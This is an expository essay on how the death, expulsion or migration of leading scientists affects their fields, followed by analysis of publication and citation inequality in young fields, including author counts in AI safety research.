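Coauthors are the people most likely to have benefited from a star, so their losses can't show whether the field as a whole is worse off. The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths win in science because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by following research topics instead of people.

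"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" used a larger pool of 12,935 elite life scientists, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61. Only 41% of the deaths were sudden, but the main results also held for those alone.

To define the topics, Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that a star published as last author in their last five years. They then used a tool in PubMed, the main database of medical research, to find papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and treated each resulting set as a subfield. The tool doesn't use data on citations or collaborations.

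Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, published a paper in 1998 on the genes that yeast cells use to form spores. Azoulay and colleagues built a subfield around that paper from the 72 related papers PubMed listed. Herskowitz was last author on 12 papers in the five years before his death, so he had 12 subfields. The 452 stars who died had 3,076 subfields in total, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no papers in common. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 more subfields around similar papers by living stars.

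"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" leaves out the star's own papers and divides the subfield's other papers into those with at least one of the star's past coauthors and those with none. After a death, papers by collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%, relative to the comparison subfields. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the rise outweighed the fall. A subfield that would have produced 11 papers by collaborators and 89 by others instead produced about 9 and 97.

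The net increase was 5.2%, but the margin of error runs from just below zero to about 11%. The American Economic Association, which published the study, put the growth at around 7% in a summary for general readers. It also quoted Azoulay as saying the change is "not a revolution."

The extra papers were unusually influential. The table ranks papers against everything published in the same year, using long-run citations.

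| Rank of the paper by citations | Change in papers by non-collaborators after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

None of the changes in the lower three quarters is distinguishable from zero. Subfields that would have produced 100 papers in the top 1% produced about 138. Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, though few of these scientists were beginners.

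These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The growth was entirely in papers that cited nothing from within the subfield, and the number of papers that didn't cite the star grew twice as fast as the number that did. The newcomers also drew on more recent research. Even so, they seem to have added to earlier approaches without overturning them, judging by a measure of how far new papers displace the work they build on.

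### Gatekeeping without gatekeepers

One obvious possibility is that the stars had been keeping these people out. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman explains why this theory appeals to people whose papers have been rejected: "It's very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes."

Azoulay and colleagues found few candidates for the role. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Excluding these stars hardly changed the results. The 2010 study found five panel members among 112 stars, so the two teams presumably counted differently, but both numbers are small.

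Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed out of a star's field because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. In support, they point out that papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% when the star had been in the more cited half, and by only 4% otherwise. The difference was greater when stars were split by funding, with rises of 18% for the better-funded half and 1% for the rest.

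But the funding result also fits another explanation. When a well-funded scientist dies, money for the topic may become available, and newcomers may follow it. The average star had received $16.6 million in NIH grants over a career. After a death, NIH awards linked to non-collaborators' papers rose by about 12%, while those linked to collaborators' papers fell by 23%. Money and outsiders arrived together, which would happen whether the star had been deterring rivals or using up the available money.

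A star's collaborators may have done more than the star to keep outsiders out of a subfield. After the deaths of the more cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but did not rise where more of them had. The increase was also larger in subfields whose papers were less alike (22%) than in those whose papers were more alike (7%). These are only correlations, because fields with well-placed insiders may differ in other ways, and not all the patterns are statistically significant.

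According to Undark, research has found that older scientists are not notably worse than younger ones at accepting revolutionary ideas, contrary to what Planck's remark implies. In Azoulay and colleagues' data, the stars who died younger account for most of the growth. The effect was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age, so the study is poor support for retiring elderly professors to make room.

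### Helping colleagues and holding back rivals

The two Azoulay studies are compatible because they measure different things. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang counted everything the coauthors published and found a drop of 5 to 8%. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin counted only papers on the star's own topics and found that collaborators' output fell by 21%. The narrower count probably explains the larger drop, since some collaborators must have moved to other subjects.

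Suppose a biologist believes that one protein starts a certain disease. Thirty colleagues publish more and better papers because they have the biologist's data, methods and advice. Another group suspects a different protein but works on something else because it expects reviewers to judge every result against the famous theory. When the biologist dies, the colleagues' output drops and the other group starts studying the protein it suspects. Whether the field gains from the death depends largely on which protein starts the disease.

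Science as a whole also gains less than the field does. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers did not publish more in total or win more grants after the star's death. Their new papers replaced work they would have done in other fields. Since the star's coauthors published less, the death probably leads to slightly fewer papers overall and changes which questions get attention.

That change might still be worth a lot. The subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum grew most, and the newcomers' papers were highly cited. But nobody knows how good the projects they abandoned would have been. In a working-paper abstract, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to keep their exalted position "a bit too long". In the published version, they dropped that sentence from the abstract and described the consequences for social welfare as ambiguous.

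For a funder, the evidence favours supporting a star and the star's rivals separately. Giving the star more money would help colleagues who depend on the star's ideas, but it could also make the topic less attractive to researchers with different ideas. A grant reserved for outsiders might bring in some of the competition that otherwise follows a star's death. Neither study tested such a policy, and it would work only if a lack of money, rather than reputation, had kept the outsiders away.

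### What deaths cannot show

The figures for the field leave out the star's own work. In the average subfield, everyone except the star published a little under four papers a year, so a net rise of 5.2% is about one extra paper every five years. Across an average star's seven subfields, that is between one and two extra papers a year. The average star had published about four a year over a career. Some of those were joint papers that the coauthors might have written anyway, but the increase could easily be too small to replace the star's own output.

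Most of the stars also died after their best-known work had spread. Colleagues can keep using a dead scientist's methods and discoveries, so a death study leaves out the value of that earlier work and measures what the star would have added in the remaining years. Azoulay and colleagues warn that a star's last years may not be typical of the whole career. They expect that most stars made a positive contribution overall, including those whose fields grew after they died.

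The results may not carry over to other kinds of research. Both Azoulay studies cover American biomedicine, a large, mature area where most scientists agree on the basic framework. Azoulay and colleagues expect succession to work differently where research needs expensive shared equipment, and where people work alone or in very small groups. They also suggest that gatekeeping could be useful when a field is just beginning, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. That possibility matters for AI safety, which has few shared assumptions.

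Death is also an extreme kind of departure, because a scientist who emigrates or changes jobs can still answer questions from old colleagues, and the new employer gains what the old one loses.

Evidence from scientists' deaths poses a further problem for recruiters, who usually have to decide whether to bring someone into a field. Suppose a biologist invents a technique at 30 and dies at 57. Every laboratory keeps using the technique, so the death prevents only the biologist's later work. If the biologist had become a lawyer instead, the laboratories would have had to wait for someone else to invent the technique. That might have taken one year or twenty, and studying what happens after the death can't show how long.

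## What happens when leading scientists are expelled, emigrate or change jobs

Political upheavals can remove a large part of a field within months, whereas a death removes one scientist, usually late in a career. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed about 15% of the researchers at German universities, and after 1991 more than 1,000 mathematicians left the collapsing Soviet Union. Most of these scientists kept working elsewhere, so economists can also study what happens when leading researchers arrive, which they cannot do with deaths.

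### Students who lost their professors

A German law of April 1933 expelled civil servants who had a Jewish parent or grandparent, along with those the government considered politically unreliable. Most professors were civil servants. Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) studied how the dismissals affected doctoral students in mathematics.

Of 224 mathematics professors in Germany, 41 lost their posts by the end of 1934. On average, their work from 1925 to 1932 had earned four times as many citations as the work of those who stayed. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost ten of its 17 professors, while the University of Munich lost none of its nine. When the Nazi education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was faring without Jewish influence, Hilbert answered, "There is really none any more." Many posts stayed empty for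 years because the states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension.

Waldinger had records of 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938, and could follow their careers for decades. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' earlier papers. He then compared how students' results changed after 1933 in departments that lost their best mathematicians and in departments that did not. (In several departments, average quality rose, because the dismissed professors had been less cited than their colleagues.)

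| Outcome | Average for all students | Estimated effect of a fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points lower |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points lower |
| Received any citations over the career | 30% | 16 percentage points lower |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 fewer |

For an average student, each of these amounts to losing about half. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) adds that the students of highly cited professors suffered most.

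The main weakness of this result is that the dismissals may have hurt students in ways that have little to do with the quality of teaching. A student who loses a supervisor halfway through a thesis has to find a new one, who may know little about the topic. Waldinger allowed for the rise in students per professor, and got the same results when he left out Jewish students, whose own careers the regime was destroying. But part of the effect may still come from the interruption, in which case a student who had never met the dismissed professor would have lost less.

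### Colleagues and coauthors

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Professors who stayed in departments with many dismissals published as much after 1933, relative to their earlier output, as those in departments with none. The quality of the dismissed colleagues made no difference. In physics and chemistry, the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small benefits from better colleagues.

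This is surprising, because when a department loses a third of its staff, those who remain have more teaching to do, which ought to reduce their research. Better chances of promotion or more grant money could have offset this, but Waldinger found no sign that those who stayed had won more promotions or grants. Using a dismissed colleague's laboratory could also have helped, but the result was similar for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who had little use for one.

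Physicists and chemists did produce less after losing a coauthor. Most joint work between professors involved different universities, so scientists could lose a coauthor even if nobody in their own department was dismissed. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced an average physicist's citation-weighted output by about 13%, and an average chemist's by 16.5%. Losing a better coauthor reduced it more. Mathematicians rarely wrote together, so Waldinger could not test the effect on them.

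The loss was confined to people who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, and physicists seem to have recovered after a few years. American medical researchers, by contrast, kept losing ground after a star's death even when their last paper with the star was long past. The coauthor figures come from a draft, so they need some caution. The abstract of the published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), reports only the result for department colleagues.

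Other evidence suggests that a department may be too large a group to show an effect. In *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, Bosquet, Combes and colleagues used a national contest in France that determines where some researchers work, which reduces the bias that arises when researchers choose their colleagues. They found that researchers benefit from colleagues who match them in specialism, age and gender, even when they don't write papers together. Waldinger had also looked within specialisms and found no effect, but his categories were as broad as "experimental physics".

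### Scientists compared with buildings

During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed many facilities at the same universities. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) used the dismissals and the bombing to compare the value of scientists and facilities. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities. The loss from the dismissals also lasted much longer.

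Departments' output fell sharply even though the remaining professors did not become less productive, because a department's total included the work of those who had left and also depended on who was hired next. According to *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017), Waldinger later traced the large fall to recruitment, since departments that had lost their stars found it harder to attract other successful scientists.

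The comparison is of little use for deciding how a university should spend its money, because a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings do not cost the same. The dismissals and the bombing also happened about a decade apart, under very different conditions. Still, the comparison suggests that a university with money can rebuild a laboratory faster than a leading group.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

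Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades. Soviet authorities opened foreign letters and required special permission to publish abroad, and the two countries came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, for every American paper, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 on integral equations but 0.06 in statistics.

When the barriers fell, some Americans were delighted. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, whose community had done a great deal of work on such problems.

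In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran tested whether this experience was typical. They identified 336 Soviet mathematicians who settled in the United States and 29,392 mathematicians who were already there. The newcomers averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared those with high and low overlap before and after 1992.

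American mathematicians whose research fields overlapped heavily with those of Soviet mathematicians published less. The fall of "around a third" that Borjas and Doran describe is for a mathematician whose correlation with the Soviet mix of fields went from zero to one, and such a person is unlikely to exist. Among the ten Americans with the most papers, the highest correlation was 0.63, and among doctoral advisers the average was 0.09.

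A more realistic figure comes from the quarter of Americans with the most overlap. Judging by their earlier careers, they should have published about 5,060 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published about 4,010, or 21% fewer. Another method, covering the years to 2008, gives a shortfall of 14%. These forecasts are rough, since the first method underestimated the output of the quarter with the least overlap by more than 25%.

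The most exposed group also wrote about a fifth fewer papers in the top tenth by citations. The few Americans (2.8%) who wrote papers with an émigré had no such decline, but no increase either. They were presumably not a random selection.

Much of the harm fell on young mathematicians. Those with less than ten years' experience were especially likely to stop publishing if they worked on Soviet subjects. Mathematicians who had started publishing after 1980 were about ten percentage points more likely to move elsewhere if their university hired an émigré, and those who moved usually went to much weaker institutions. Hiring an émigré did not make more senior mathematicians any more likely to leave.

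The émigrés' own doctoral students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only 3% of students had an émigré adviser, and students whose American advisers worked on Soviet subjects published less than before. Borjas and Doran roughly calculate that this loss was larger than the gain to the émigrés' students.

The total output of American mathematics did not clearly rise or fall. In the 1990s, the Americans published about 607 fewer papers a year than their earlier careers predicted, while the émigrés published 371. Over the longer period, the Americans' shortfall was 149 papers a year and the émigrés published 433. Neither the net loss in the 1990s nor the net gain over the longer period is statistically distinguishable from zero.

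These findings could instead reflect the end of the Cold War, which may have reduced funding for, or interest in, the subjects the Soviets favoured. Borjas and Doran allowed for separate trends in each of 63 fields and got much the same results. The decline was also larger in countries that received more émigrés. A harder problem is that papers are a poor measure of progress when journals print a roughly fixed number of them, since a great theorem that replaces a dull one leaves the count unchanged. Citations rose slightly overall, but the increase was not statistically significant.

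### The mathematicians who stayed behind

Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* (2015) studies the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union after nearly 10% of its active mathematicians had left. Some had lost people working on the same topics, some had lost colleagues in their department, and some had lost coauthors.

Emigration was not random, since mathematicians in declining departments had more reason to go. Borjas and Doran therefore used the share of each person's peers who were Jewish to predict how many of those peers would emigrate. Jewish mathematicians had faced discrimination and were more eager to leave, and nobody choosing a topic or a coauthor in the 1980s could have foreseen the exodus.

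For every 10% of a topic's researchers who emigrated, those who stayed published about 7% more papers a year, the reverse of the American result. Losing department colleagues had no consistent effect, and neither did losing coauthors for the average mathematician. But among the 5% with the best collaborators, output fell by 8% for every 10% of their coauthors who left.

The method would give misleading results if topics with many Jewish mathematicians did better after 1991 for other reasons, such as stronger demand from foreign journals. The figures also come from a period when Soviet science was losing funding and competition for what remained was probably unusually fierce.

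### When a star changes jobs

Ordinary job moves are much more common than expulsions, but harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues studied 140 departments of evolutionary biology between 1980 and 2008. After a star arrived, a department's output per scientist rose by 46%. Most of the rise came from scientists who joined after the star, whose average quality was 64% higher. Scientists already in the department showed no net gain. Those who worked on related subjects became more productive, while those who worked on unrelated ones became relatively less productive, perhaps because money and posts shifted to the star's subject.

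A star may choose a department that is already improving, or a large donation may pay for both the star and a new building. Agrawal and colleagues ran further tests and still advise caution about cause and effect. Even if the star caused the improvement, much of it came at the expense of the departments that the new recruits would otherwise have joined. A university president could reasonably pay a great deal for such a hire, but a funder who cares about the whole field should pay less.

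### AI professors who leave for companies

Since the early 2000s, technology companies have hired many AI professors away from universities. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied departures between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from universities that lost more AI professors went on to create fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear for the loss of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students had learned less about AI.

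This agrees with what happened to German doctoral students, but the evidence is weaker because professors choose when to leave. Companies hire most heavily from a department when its skills are in demand, which is also when its students get attractive job offers. If a student then joins Google instead of founding a company, the professor's departure would appear to be the cause. Gofman and Jin tested for shocks to particular cities and universities and thought them unlikely to explain the result. Start-ups are also a poor measure of research, and counting them leaves out whatever the professor and former students achieve inside companies.

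### Why colleagues lose less than students and coauthors

The table compares the effects by people's relationship to the scientists who moved.

| Relationship | When the scientists left | When the scientists arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | Much less successful careers in Germany | Higher output for émigrés' students in America, lower for students of their American competitors |
| Department colleagues | No clear effect in Germany or the Soviet Union | No net effect in biology, with gains in related subjects and losses in others |
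| Coauthors | Losses of 13% to 16.5% in Germany; in the Soviet Union, losses only for those with the best coauthors | No decline in highly cited papers for Americans who wrote with émigrés |
| Others working on the same topics | Higher output in the Soviet Union | Output 14% to 21% lower for the most exposed Americans |

An abstract for an early version of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the difference between students and professors to their contacts. Established professors exchange ideas with people at other universities, and in the 1930s they did so constantly by letter. A German chemistry professor might have worked for years with someone in another city and barely discussed research with the physical chemist next door, so losing that neighbour would have done little harm to the professor's work. A doctoral student does not yet know people at other universities and relies on whoever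 is in the building.

The people a scientist leaves behind may also inherit posts, students, grants or journal space, which can cancel out the loss of good advice. Coauthors lose more advice than others because they work with the scientist directly. Competitors on the same topic may never have received any, so they mostly gain.

### Fixed posts and crowding out

Crowding out depends on how many jobs there are. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments in America had 6,008 full-time faculty members with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so there was little room for hundreds of experienced newcomers. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all refused. In 1991, unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12%.

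Suppose a mathematics department with ten posts hires an émigré who will write 27 papers over the next 17 years. The post would otherwise have gone to a young American who would have written 15 papers in that time, but who instead takes a job on Wall Street and writes none. Mathematics gains 12 papers. If a foundation had paid for an eleventh post, the department could have hired both, and mathematics would have gained all 27, provided that journals had room for them.

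The young American might also have become much better than anyone expected. A department that fills its posts with proven researchers never finds out whether he or she would have. Borjas and Doran point out that many of the displaced mathematicians were young and perhaps near their peak.

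## Publication records of young fields, including AI safety

The Soviet émigrés joined an old subject in which other people already held most of the posts. A new field has few established researchers, and its earliest members can choose its problems and methods and train many of the people who follow. That could concentrate output and influence among even fewer people than usual. But most people in a fast-growing field joined recently, so their paper counts are hard to interpret.

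### Short records and many newcomers

Wagner-Döbler and Berg (1995), in *The Dependence of Lotka's Law on the Selection of Time Periods*, examined publications in mathematical logic from 1874 to 1990 and found that the results of a Lotka count depend heavily on the period chosen. A period that includes only part of many authors' careers gives a steeper distribution, with more authors who have a single paper and fewer who have many. They showed for two subfields of logic that this effect can be stronger when a field is expanding and many of its authors are new.

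Suppose everyone in a new field writes exactly one paper every two years. The field has 100 members in its first two years, another 200 join in the next two, and another 400 in the two after that. After six years, 400 people have one paper, 200 have two and 100 have three. So 57% of authors have a single paper, close to the 61% that Lotka's law implies, although everyone publishes at the same rate. If the number of newcomers tripled every two years instead of doubling, the figure would be 69%.

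When Wagner-Döbler and Berg compared logicians who had been active for the same number of years, the characteristic shape of Lotka's law disappeared completely. Much of the inequality in ordinary counts of logicians' papers therefore seems to come from differences in career length. Logicians are still unequal, though, because career length is partly a result of success. Someone who proves nothing of interest for five years is likely to leave, and comparing people with equally long careers hides the difference between those who leave and those who stay.

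Short careers also limit how far one researcher's output can exceed another's, and every career in a six-year-old field is short. Delabays and Tyloo added a finite career span to a model of cumulative advantage and obtained tails like those they had found in real journals.

Gupta and Karisiddappa (2000), in *Application of Statistical Models to the Collaborative Publications Data*, counted 7,877 publications from 1896 to 1980 in theoretical population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread through populations. Only 351 of them, less than 5%, appeared from 1916 to 1935, while R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright were working out the basic theory. More than half appeared in the last ten years of that period. A Lotka count for all the years from 1896 to 1980 would mostly describe people who joined the field long after its founders had done their main work.

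From 1926 to 1930 population genetics produced about 20 publications a year, so someone who wrote two a year supplied about a tenth of the total. From 1976 to 1980 it produced 445 a year, and the same person would have supplied less than half of 1%. One researcher can matter a great deal to a young field simply because the field is small, even if output is no more unequal than in other fields. Single authors wrote 94% of population genetics publications from 1911 to 1915 and 61% from 1976 to 1980, so the choice between giving coauthors full or fractional credit matters much less for the early years.

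Fields grow mainly by adding people rather than by raising output per person. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) reports that papers per author rise only very weakly as the number of authors grows. *Publish or perish*, a study of more than three million authors in the INSPEC database of physics and engineering, reports that the percentage of scientists with long careers fell steadily between 1969 and 2004. A Lotka exponent from a young field is therefore poor evidence that its members are unusually equal or unequal, unless the comparison field has grown at a similar rate.

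### The first papers

Citations show a different pattern, because the first papers in a field have years to collect them and few rivals. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out how large this advantage should be if Price's theory of cumulative advantage is right. In the model, authors choose which earlier papers to cite with a probability proportional to the citations each paper already has, plus a constant r. The constant gives papers with no citations a chance of getting some. The expected number of citations to a paper is then

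r(t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

Here t is the paper's position in the field's history, from 0 for the first paper to 1 for the latest, and α is the exponent of the power law that the most cited papers follow. The formula has no term for the paper's quality.

Newman tested the model on 2,407 physics papers about the theory of networks, published between June 1998 and June 2008. He estimated r as 6.38 and α as 2.28 from the distribution of citations, without using the papers' dates, which makes this a fair test. With these values, the model predicts 227 citations for a paper that appears 1% of the way through the field's history, 32 for one that appears 10% of the way through, and five for one at the halfway point. The data agreed well with the formula. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, while the second tenth averaged 26, although they appeared only a little later.

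The sample somewhat favours early papers. Newman built it from five well-known early works and the papers that cited them, so those five were bound to have many citations. The most cited paper in the sample had 2,623 citations, which raised the average for the first tenth by about 11. Without that paper, the first tenth would still have a much higher average than the second.

Another test used the 1999 paper by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert that started research on "scale-free" networks, which had 11,982 citations by October 2016. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) compared it with 692 later papers that had "scale-free networks" in their titles. The 1999 paper had almost ten times as many citations as the trend among the later papers predicted. A simple model of cumulative advantage predicts a gap of about that size, because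 at the start there is no other paper to cite. The study presents this as an unusually clean case, since few research areas begin with a single paper.

Newman also found a similar first-mover advantage over 24 years in papers on "strange matter", a hypothetical substance in particle physics, but none in papers on stem cells in adult brains. Newman's explanation is that the stem-cell papers belonged to a larger literature on neural stem cells and had not created a field of their own, so they had plenty of older work to cite.

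The advantage of being first may be partly deserved. Newman accepts that scientists should usually get credit for bringing a problem to others' attention, even if the details of their paper don't matter in the end. Although his model fits well without assuming any differences in quality, some later papers received far more citations than it predicts. But priority often depends on timing. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and attributes the citation gap between them to which paper came out first.

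To allow for timing, Newman calculated how many standard deviations each paper's citations were above the average for papers published at about the same time. A 2006 paper on the evolution of cooperation had only 63 citations but was 7.2 standard deviations above average, slightly more than the 7.1 for the paper with 2,623 citations. The best papers by this measure were spread fairly evenly over the ten years, whereas a list of the most cited papers would have been mostly early ones.

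### From small fields to large ones

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2022) followed 72 fields on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals publish them. It divided each field's life into five stages, from creation to late decay. Papers from the creation stage averaged about two authors, compared with 4.5 in late decay. Creation-stage papers were also the most disruptive, meaning later papers tended to cite them without citing the work they had built on.

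The founders seem to have been young and unusually productive. On average they were 8% of the way through their list of arXiv papers, compared with 60% for authors in late decay, and they posted 55 papers over their careers, compared with 27. But these figures probably exaggerate both differences. arXiv opened in 1991, so a 60-year-old professor who first posted a paper in 1992 would count as a beginner. Singh and colleagues could also follow only authors with an ORCID number, an identifier introduced in 2012. Anyone who helped found a field in the 1990s and then left research is unlikely to have one, so the data mostly cover founders who stayed in research.

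Papers from the second stage, adoption, had more citations than those from the creation stage. This does not necessarily conflict with Newman, because the creation stage covers only about the first 2.5% of a field's activity and the adoption stage runs from there to 16%, so Newman's first tenth would include papers from both. Also, many of Singh and colleagues' fields, such as combinatorics and materials science, were old subjects that had only been given a label on a new website.

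As fields become very large, their most cited papers become harder to displace. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, citations became more concentrated as the subject grew.

| Papers published in a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
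|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

Chu and Evans also compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation was about 0.25 when a subject had 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 when it had 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. Chu and Evans think that readers who face too many new papers turn to the famous ones, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any one to spread.

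Large fields are usually older, so age could be the cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans control for the year and for differences between subjects. They estimate that a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a subject's growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year would raise the correlation by 0.18, much less than the 0.49 in the simple comparison.

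Chance may explain part of what remains. Two papers that attract about 10 and 12 citations a year will often swap places, but two that attract 1,000 and 1,200 almost never will, so a ranking based on larger numbers is more stable even if readers behave the same way. This objection doesn't apply to another of Chu and Evans's results, that a new paper is less likely ever to reach the top 0.1% if many others appear in the same year. The papers that did reach it typically took nine years in small fields and less than one in the largest. Such a fast rise presumably favours authors and laboratories that already have many readers.

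AI safety could follow either pattern. *Whose Safety?* counts 1,282 AI safety conference papers in 2025, which would put the field near the small end of Chu and Evans's range, where the list of leading papers still changes a lot from year to year. But artificial intelligence as a whole is one of the ten largest subjects in their data. If safety researchers mainly cite general machine learning papers, their field may resemble Newman's stem-cell example, in which the first papers had no special advantage.

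### The phage group

Counts of papers and citations are a poor guide to founders' influence on a field, as the early history of molecular biology shows. In the 1940s, a few scientists in America began using phages, viruses that infect bacteria, to study genes. Max Delbrück, a physicist from Germany, and Salvador Luria, a microbiologist from Italy, led the group. Alfred Hershey, an American bacteriologist, soon joined them.

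In 1943, Luria and Delbrück published an experiment on how bacteria become resistant to phages. They grew many separate cultures, added phages to each and counted the survivors. If contact with the phages caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none and some had hundreds. Luria and Delbrück concluded that resistance came from random mutations before the phages arrived, because a mutation that happened early in a culture's growth had time to leave many descendants. (The numbers of survivors were heavy-tailed, although the bacteria all had the same chance of mutating.)

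Delbrück's other contributions were less likely to appear in a list of publications. In 1944, he persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages and the same strain of bacteria so that laboratories could compare results. In 1945, he and his colleagues started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, that continued for a quarter of a century. One early student was Seymour Benzer, a physicist who later mapped the inside of a gene. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, did his doctorate with Luria. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

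Molecular biology had more than three creators, but much of its best-known history comes from the phage group itself. In 1966, Watson and two other members edited a book of memoirs called *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*. John Kendrew, a British crystallographer, objected that it left out the people who had used X-rays to study the structure of large molecules. Watson and Francis Crick depended on such work, including Rosalind Franklin's. In 1944, Oswald Avery's laboratory in New York, also outside the group, produced the first strong evidence that genes are made of DNA.

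The agreement on seven phages also left out an important kind. All seven kill the bacteria they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant inside a cell for generations. Delbrück doubted for years that this happened. André Lwoff, who worked in Paris and had not built his research around the seven, showed that it did. His laboratory's studies of dormant phages helped reveal how cells switch genes on and off. A leader who gives a new field common methods can speed up everyone's work and still steer most researchers away from something important.

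### Author counts in AI safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected figures that allow a rough Lotka count for AI safety. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 were about safety, 2,959 were about ethics (present harms such as bias, discrimination and surveillance), and 609 were a mixture. These papers had 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 (22%) had written two or more of them.

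With an exponent of a instead of Lotka's 2, the share of authors with exactly one paper is

1 / (1 + 1/2ᵃ + 1/3ᵃ + …)

Setting this equal to 78% gives an a of about 2.7. If the same power law held for the whole population, the top 1% (about 207 people) would each have about ten or more papers and together account for about 15% of all authorships.

A study of AI research in general shows how unreliable such an extrapolation can be. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, found 9,734 papers on artificial intelligence from 2008 to 2017 in Web of Science. Of the 23,460 authors, 81% had written only one. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that Lotka's inverse-square law holds, but their own test contradicts this. The fitted exponent was 2.84, and with an exponent of 2 the predicted and actual distributions differed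 by up to 20 percentage points, about 11 times more than the test allowed.

With an exponent of 2.84, the top 1% of these authors should have about 12% of the authorships. Their actual share, calculated from the totals that Ahmad and colleagues give, was about 7%. This is much less than the 17% that the top 1% of Lotka's chemists had, but it doesn't mean that output is spread more evenly among AI researchers, because Ahmad and colleagues searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which many papers on machine learning never use. Someone who wrote 20 papers on neural networks and used the phrase in one of them would be counted as having written one paper.

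The exponent of 2.7 for safety and ethics has similar problems. It depends only on the share of authors with one paper, so it contains no information about the most prolific people. The six-year period is also short for a field that grew as fast as AI safety, and Roytburg and Miller's data do not include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. Both limits make the distribution look steeper than it would over complete careers.

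Safety is also hard to separate from ethics once a dataset has combined them. Roytburg and Miller classed 9,634 authors as pure safety researchers and 3,792 as mixed. Of the pure safety authors, 13% had at least two papers, compared with 61% of the mixed authors. But the more papers someone writes, the more likely one is to mention an ethics topic, which makes the author "mixed". Counting only the pure safety authors gives an exponent of about 3.3, and adding the mixed authors lowers it to about 2.5. The true figure for safety could be anywhere in that range, or outside it, since some of the mixed authors' papers were only about ethics.

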